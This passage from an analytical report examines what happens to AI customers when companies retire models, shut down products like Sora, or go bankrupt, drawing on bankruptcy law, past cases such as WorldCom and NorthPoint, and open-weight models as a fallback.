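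In a downturn, a company with idle chips would save little by limiting its subscribers, so it would be more likely to raise prices, though rivals with idle chips would make that difficult. GitHub has to pay several other companies for models it offers in Copilot, so it would benefit from a glut of chips only if those companies lowered their prices.

### Older models

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. Business customers could keep it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o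 and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers who build a model into their own software can generally use it for longer than ChatGPT users can. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, but developers can use it until April 2027. They can use GPT-4o until 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring models in general release, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule, but it announced GPT-4o's end only three months ahead. One poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

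A model that few people use is still expensive to serve, because each model needs its own chips with its parameters loaded. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost of keeping models available is roughly proportional to the number a company serves. Anthropic has still kept Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, available to paying subscribers and to developers who request access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes this as an experiment and does not commit to doing the same for other models.

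OpenAI may also sell a developer dedicated capacity for a model it has shut down. A customer who pays for a whole server covers the cost of keeping the model available, so the AI company has no financial reason to refuse. In a downturn, a large company that depended on an old model could probably pay to keep it, but small users would probably have to switch to another model.

### Side products

OpenAI launched its video app, Sora, in September 2025, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January its downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and in March OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal ended before any money changed hands.

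Sora had fewer than half a million daily users and was losing about $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. That is more than $2 per user per day, or over $60 a month, compared with $20 a month for ChatGPT's basic subscription. But the total loss was about $365 million a year, less than 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026, so it is very unlikely to have been the main reason for the closure.

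OpenAI shut down its Sora video app because it wanted the chips for other products. It told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*). Tangermann cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company needed capacity for its coding and business products (*The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*). The Sora team had also proposed training a new video model, which OpenAI judged too expensive.

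OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April but let developers use Sora until 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) treats the closure as part of a general move towards business customers. In a glut of chips, keeping Sora running would have cost OpenAI much less, so a similar product might survive for a while, but it would still be vulnerable because video products need expensive new models to keep up with rivals.

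### What bankruptcy law does to a running service

A company can run out of money even if its models earn more than they cost to run. In the United States it would probably file under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises its debts or looks for a buyer. Under Chapter 7, a trustee closes the business and sells its assets.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI versions of fictional characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, according to court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had sued the company over teenagers who harmed themselves or died by suicide.

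The title of Koebler (2026), *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, states a much wider conclusion from the case. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) stresses that computing costs rise with every conversation. Anthropic's computing costs also rise with use, but its revenue rises faster. According to McKim's *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (2026), Character.AI also faced lawsuits and had lost its founders to Google, which licensed its technology. The case is weak evidence about companies that sell frontier models to businesses, though it shows how quickly a rival can hire away the people who make a model valuable.

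Filing for bankruptcy stops creditors from seizing a company's assets. A supplier generally can't cancel a contract just because its customer is bankrupt, or refuse service because of old unpaid bills, but the customer has to pay for what it uses from then on. The bankrupt company can keep or reject each contract. To keep one, it has to pay what it owes under it. If it rejects one, the other party gets a claim for damages, which usually ranks with other unsecured debts and may be only partly paid.

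These rules would help an AI company whose main burden was compute it no longer needed. Orrin's contracts would soon require it to spend $14 billion a year on compute, more than its revenue. If it stopped research and rejected the contracts it didn't need, it would have $4 billion a year left over. Its creditors would then recover more from a running company than from a closed one, and the cloud companies would have a strong reason to offer it cheaper contracts.

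If Orrin went bankrupt, it would have to borrow to pay for its first weeks of compute, and its best researchers and largest customers might leave before the court approved a plan.

### Who could go on serving the model

A buyer could run a model with a copy of its weights, the parameters that training produces. At one byte each, 1.6 trillion parameters fit on a single large drive. Under section 363 of the bankruptcy code, a company can sell assets free of earlier claims, which makes the assets much more attractive to buyers.

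Selling an AI model is harder than selling a building because the seller may not own everything the model depends on. Morency (2026) recommends treating the model as a bundle of connected rights, some of which may not be transferable. A start-up often owns only its adaptations of another company's model (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026). Licences to data or software may also forbid transfer, and courts have held that a non-exclusive licence can remain untransferable in bankruptcy (Morgan Lewis, *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, 2026). Courts disagree on whether a bankrupt company may even keep such a licence without the licensor's consent, and the federal appeals court that covers Delaware has held that it may not.

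Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that some AI assets may not be transferable without consent or regulatory clearance. Privacy law can also block the sale of users' data to a buyer who wants to train on it, according to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*.

OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models, so they avoid the start-ups' biggest difficulty. Their weights would be among their most valuable assets, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be among the buyers with enough chips to use them. Competition authorities might object to those buyers, and the government would probably block a Chinese one. A sale would have to be quick, since a leading model can lose its lead within months. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but that promise does not bind a buyer.

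Cloud platforms that already host a model might not need to buy it to keep offering it. Under section 365(n), a company that holds a licence to intellectual property can keep its rights even when a bankrupt licensor rejects the contract, as long as it continues to pay. Microsoft is well placed to use this protection because an October 2025 agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Whether Amazon and Google could keep serving Claude depends on contracts that are not public.

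Platforms already set some retirement dates themselves. In February 2026, Hardip Patel (2026), a developer, asked Microsoft whether GPT-4o mini would leave Microsoft's cloud when the model left ChatGPT, and learned that the dates were separate. Alex (2026), another developer, found that Microsoft's platform would retire a version of Sora in June, although OpenAI had promised access until September.

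Most customers have only bought a service and hold no copy of the model, so section 365(n) wouldn't help them. A court is unlikely to order a bankrupt company to run its servers for them. If the company rejected their contracts, they would become unsecured creditors, as would anyone who had paid in advance. If the company had promised them six months' notice, they could claim damages but would still lose access to the model.

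### NorthPoint, Nirvanix and WorldCom

Customers fared very differently in earlier technology failures. NorthPoint sold high-speed internet lines in the United States, mostly through other internet providers. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2001, after a merger with Verizon collapsed. AT&T bought its equipment for $135 million but did not take over its customers, and NorthPoint began shutting down its network in late March. About 100,000 lines stopped working within days.

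Nirvanix, which stored companies' data in the cloud, gave customers about two weeks in September 2013 to remove their files, then extended the deadline to 15 October. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 October. Moving very large amounts of data over the internet can take weeks, so the short notice hurt these customers more than it would have hurt customers who only had to connect to another supplier.

WorldCom, a telephone and internet company, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history in July 2002, after an accounting fraud. It arranged loans of up to $2 billion to keep operating, and its customers hardly noticed the bankruptcy. The company emerged in 2004 as MCI with far less debt and later became part of Verizon.

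| | NorthPoint | Nirvanix | WorldCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments covered running costs | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| Money to operate in bankruptcy | Ran out in about ten weeks | Very little | Loans of up to $2 billion |
| New owner for the running service | None | None | Its creditors |
| Service to customers | Ended within days | Ended within about a month | Continued |

WorldCom's network brought in more than it cost to run, and creditors recovered more by keeping it open. NorthPoint owed much less, but its network was shut down because it was worth more to AT&T as equipment than as a business.

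Anthropic looks much more like WorldCom, since without research spending it would have made about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026. OpenAI is a harder case because it lost money in 2025 even without research spending. But its revenue has covered the direct cost of serving customers, and a court-supervised reorganisation would cut marketing and free use heavily. Small companies that sell below cost, like some start-ups that build on other companies' models, are closer to NorthPoint.

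AI companies are more fragile than a telephone network because their customers can switch more easily. Businesses could not quickly replace WorldCom's lines, but most large companies already use several families of models, so a bankrupt AI company could lose revenue very quickly even if its service kept working. Easy switching also means its customers would suffer less than Nirvanix's did, provided they kept copies of any data they had stored with it.

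### Open-weight models as a fallback

A developer can stop offering an open-weight model on its own website, but it can't remove the copies that other people have downloaded. Those copies can run without any contact with the developer. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and the Apache licence, another common choice, is explicitly irrevocable. Some other licences have conditions that a user can break, so a company that wants a fallback should read the licence before relying on a model.

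Customers can't keep using a closed product after the company shuts it down. Before Sora's shutdown, a user started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum asking the company to release the weights of Sora 2.

Buying access from a hosting company is usually the cheapest way to use a large open-weight model. Several companies can host the same model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the chips, and a customer can replace a failed host by changing a few settings. SemiAnalysis estimates the chip cost of agent work on GLM 5.3 at about $0.03 per million tokens, before the host's profit.

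Running a large model privately makes sense only for a company with a lot of work for it. An eight-chip B300 server, which can run DeepSeek V4 Pro for hundreds of agents at once, costs about $200,000 a year. Three servers and two engineers might cost $1.2 million a year, compared with the $3 million that the hypothetical software company with 1,000 programmers pays for its coding agent. A firm with ten programmers would pay far too much for a server that was usually idle.

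Smaller models need much less memory. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. At half a byte each, its 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory.

The best closed models are still better than open models at difficult work. Open models small enough to run on a personal computer are several months behind by Epoch AI's measures, and the gap could be larger on serious knowledge work. If a company switched to one of these models, the time its workers wasted on failed attempts could cost more than it saved on tokens.

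Switching could take days for a firm that has already tested a substitute and adapted its instructions, but might take months for one that starts after its supplier has failed.

A long downturn could stop new open-weight models from appearing. MiniMax and Z.ai both lost several times their revenue in 2025, and their backers could stop funding them. But if the leading companies also trained less, the open models people had already downloaded would go out of date more slowly.

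### Whether a government would step in

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that a federal guarantee, or "backstop", could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the remark within a day. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other companies would replace any that failed.

Supporters of a rescue could argue that many businesses and government agencies depend on two companies, which owe enormous sums to a small group of suppliers and lenders. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, the losses would spread to people who had never bought AI. A government might also fear that a hurried sale would put advanced model weights in the wrong hands, or that researchers would leave for a rival country.

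There are strong reasons not to guarantee the companies' contracts. Lenders who expect a rescue take more risk and charge less for it, while taxpayers bear the losses. A rescue would also be unfair to Google and other rivals that had managed their money better. The sums are also very large. Anthropic alone has commitments of about $450 billion to the end of 2030, while the US Treasury put about $80 billion into the car industry after the 2008 crash and got about $70 billion back.

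Keeping a service running would cost far less than bailing out its shareholders. OpenAI's cost of revenue was $3.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so a loan of that size would have covered three months of service even if no customer had paid. The government could require repayment before the company's older debts, as lenders to bankrupt companies usually do, and private lenders might well offer such a loan before the government did.

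The government could also help as a customer. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, went bankrupt in 1999 after spending about $5 billion on its network, and its owners planned to let the satellites burn up in the atmosphere. In late 2000 new investors bought the system for $25 million, and the Defense Department signed a two-year contract worth $72 million. The satellites stayed in use, but the original investors lost nearly everything.
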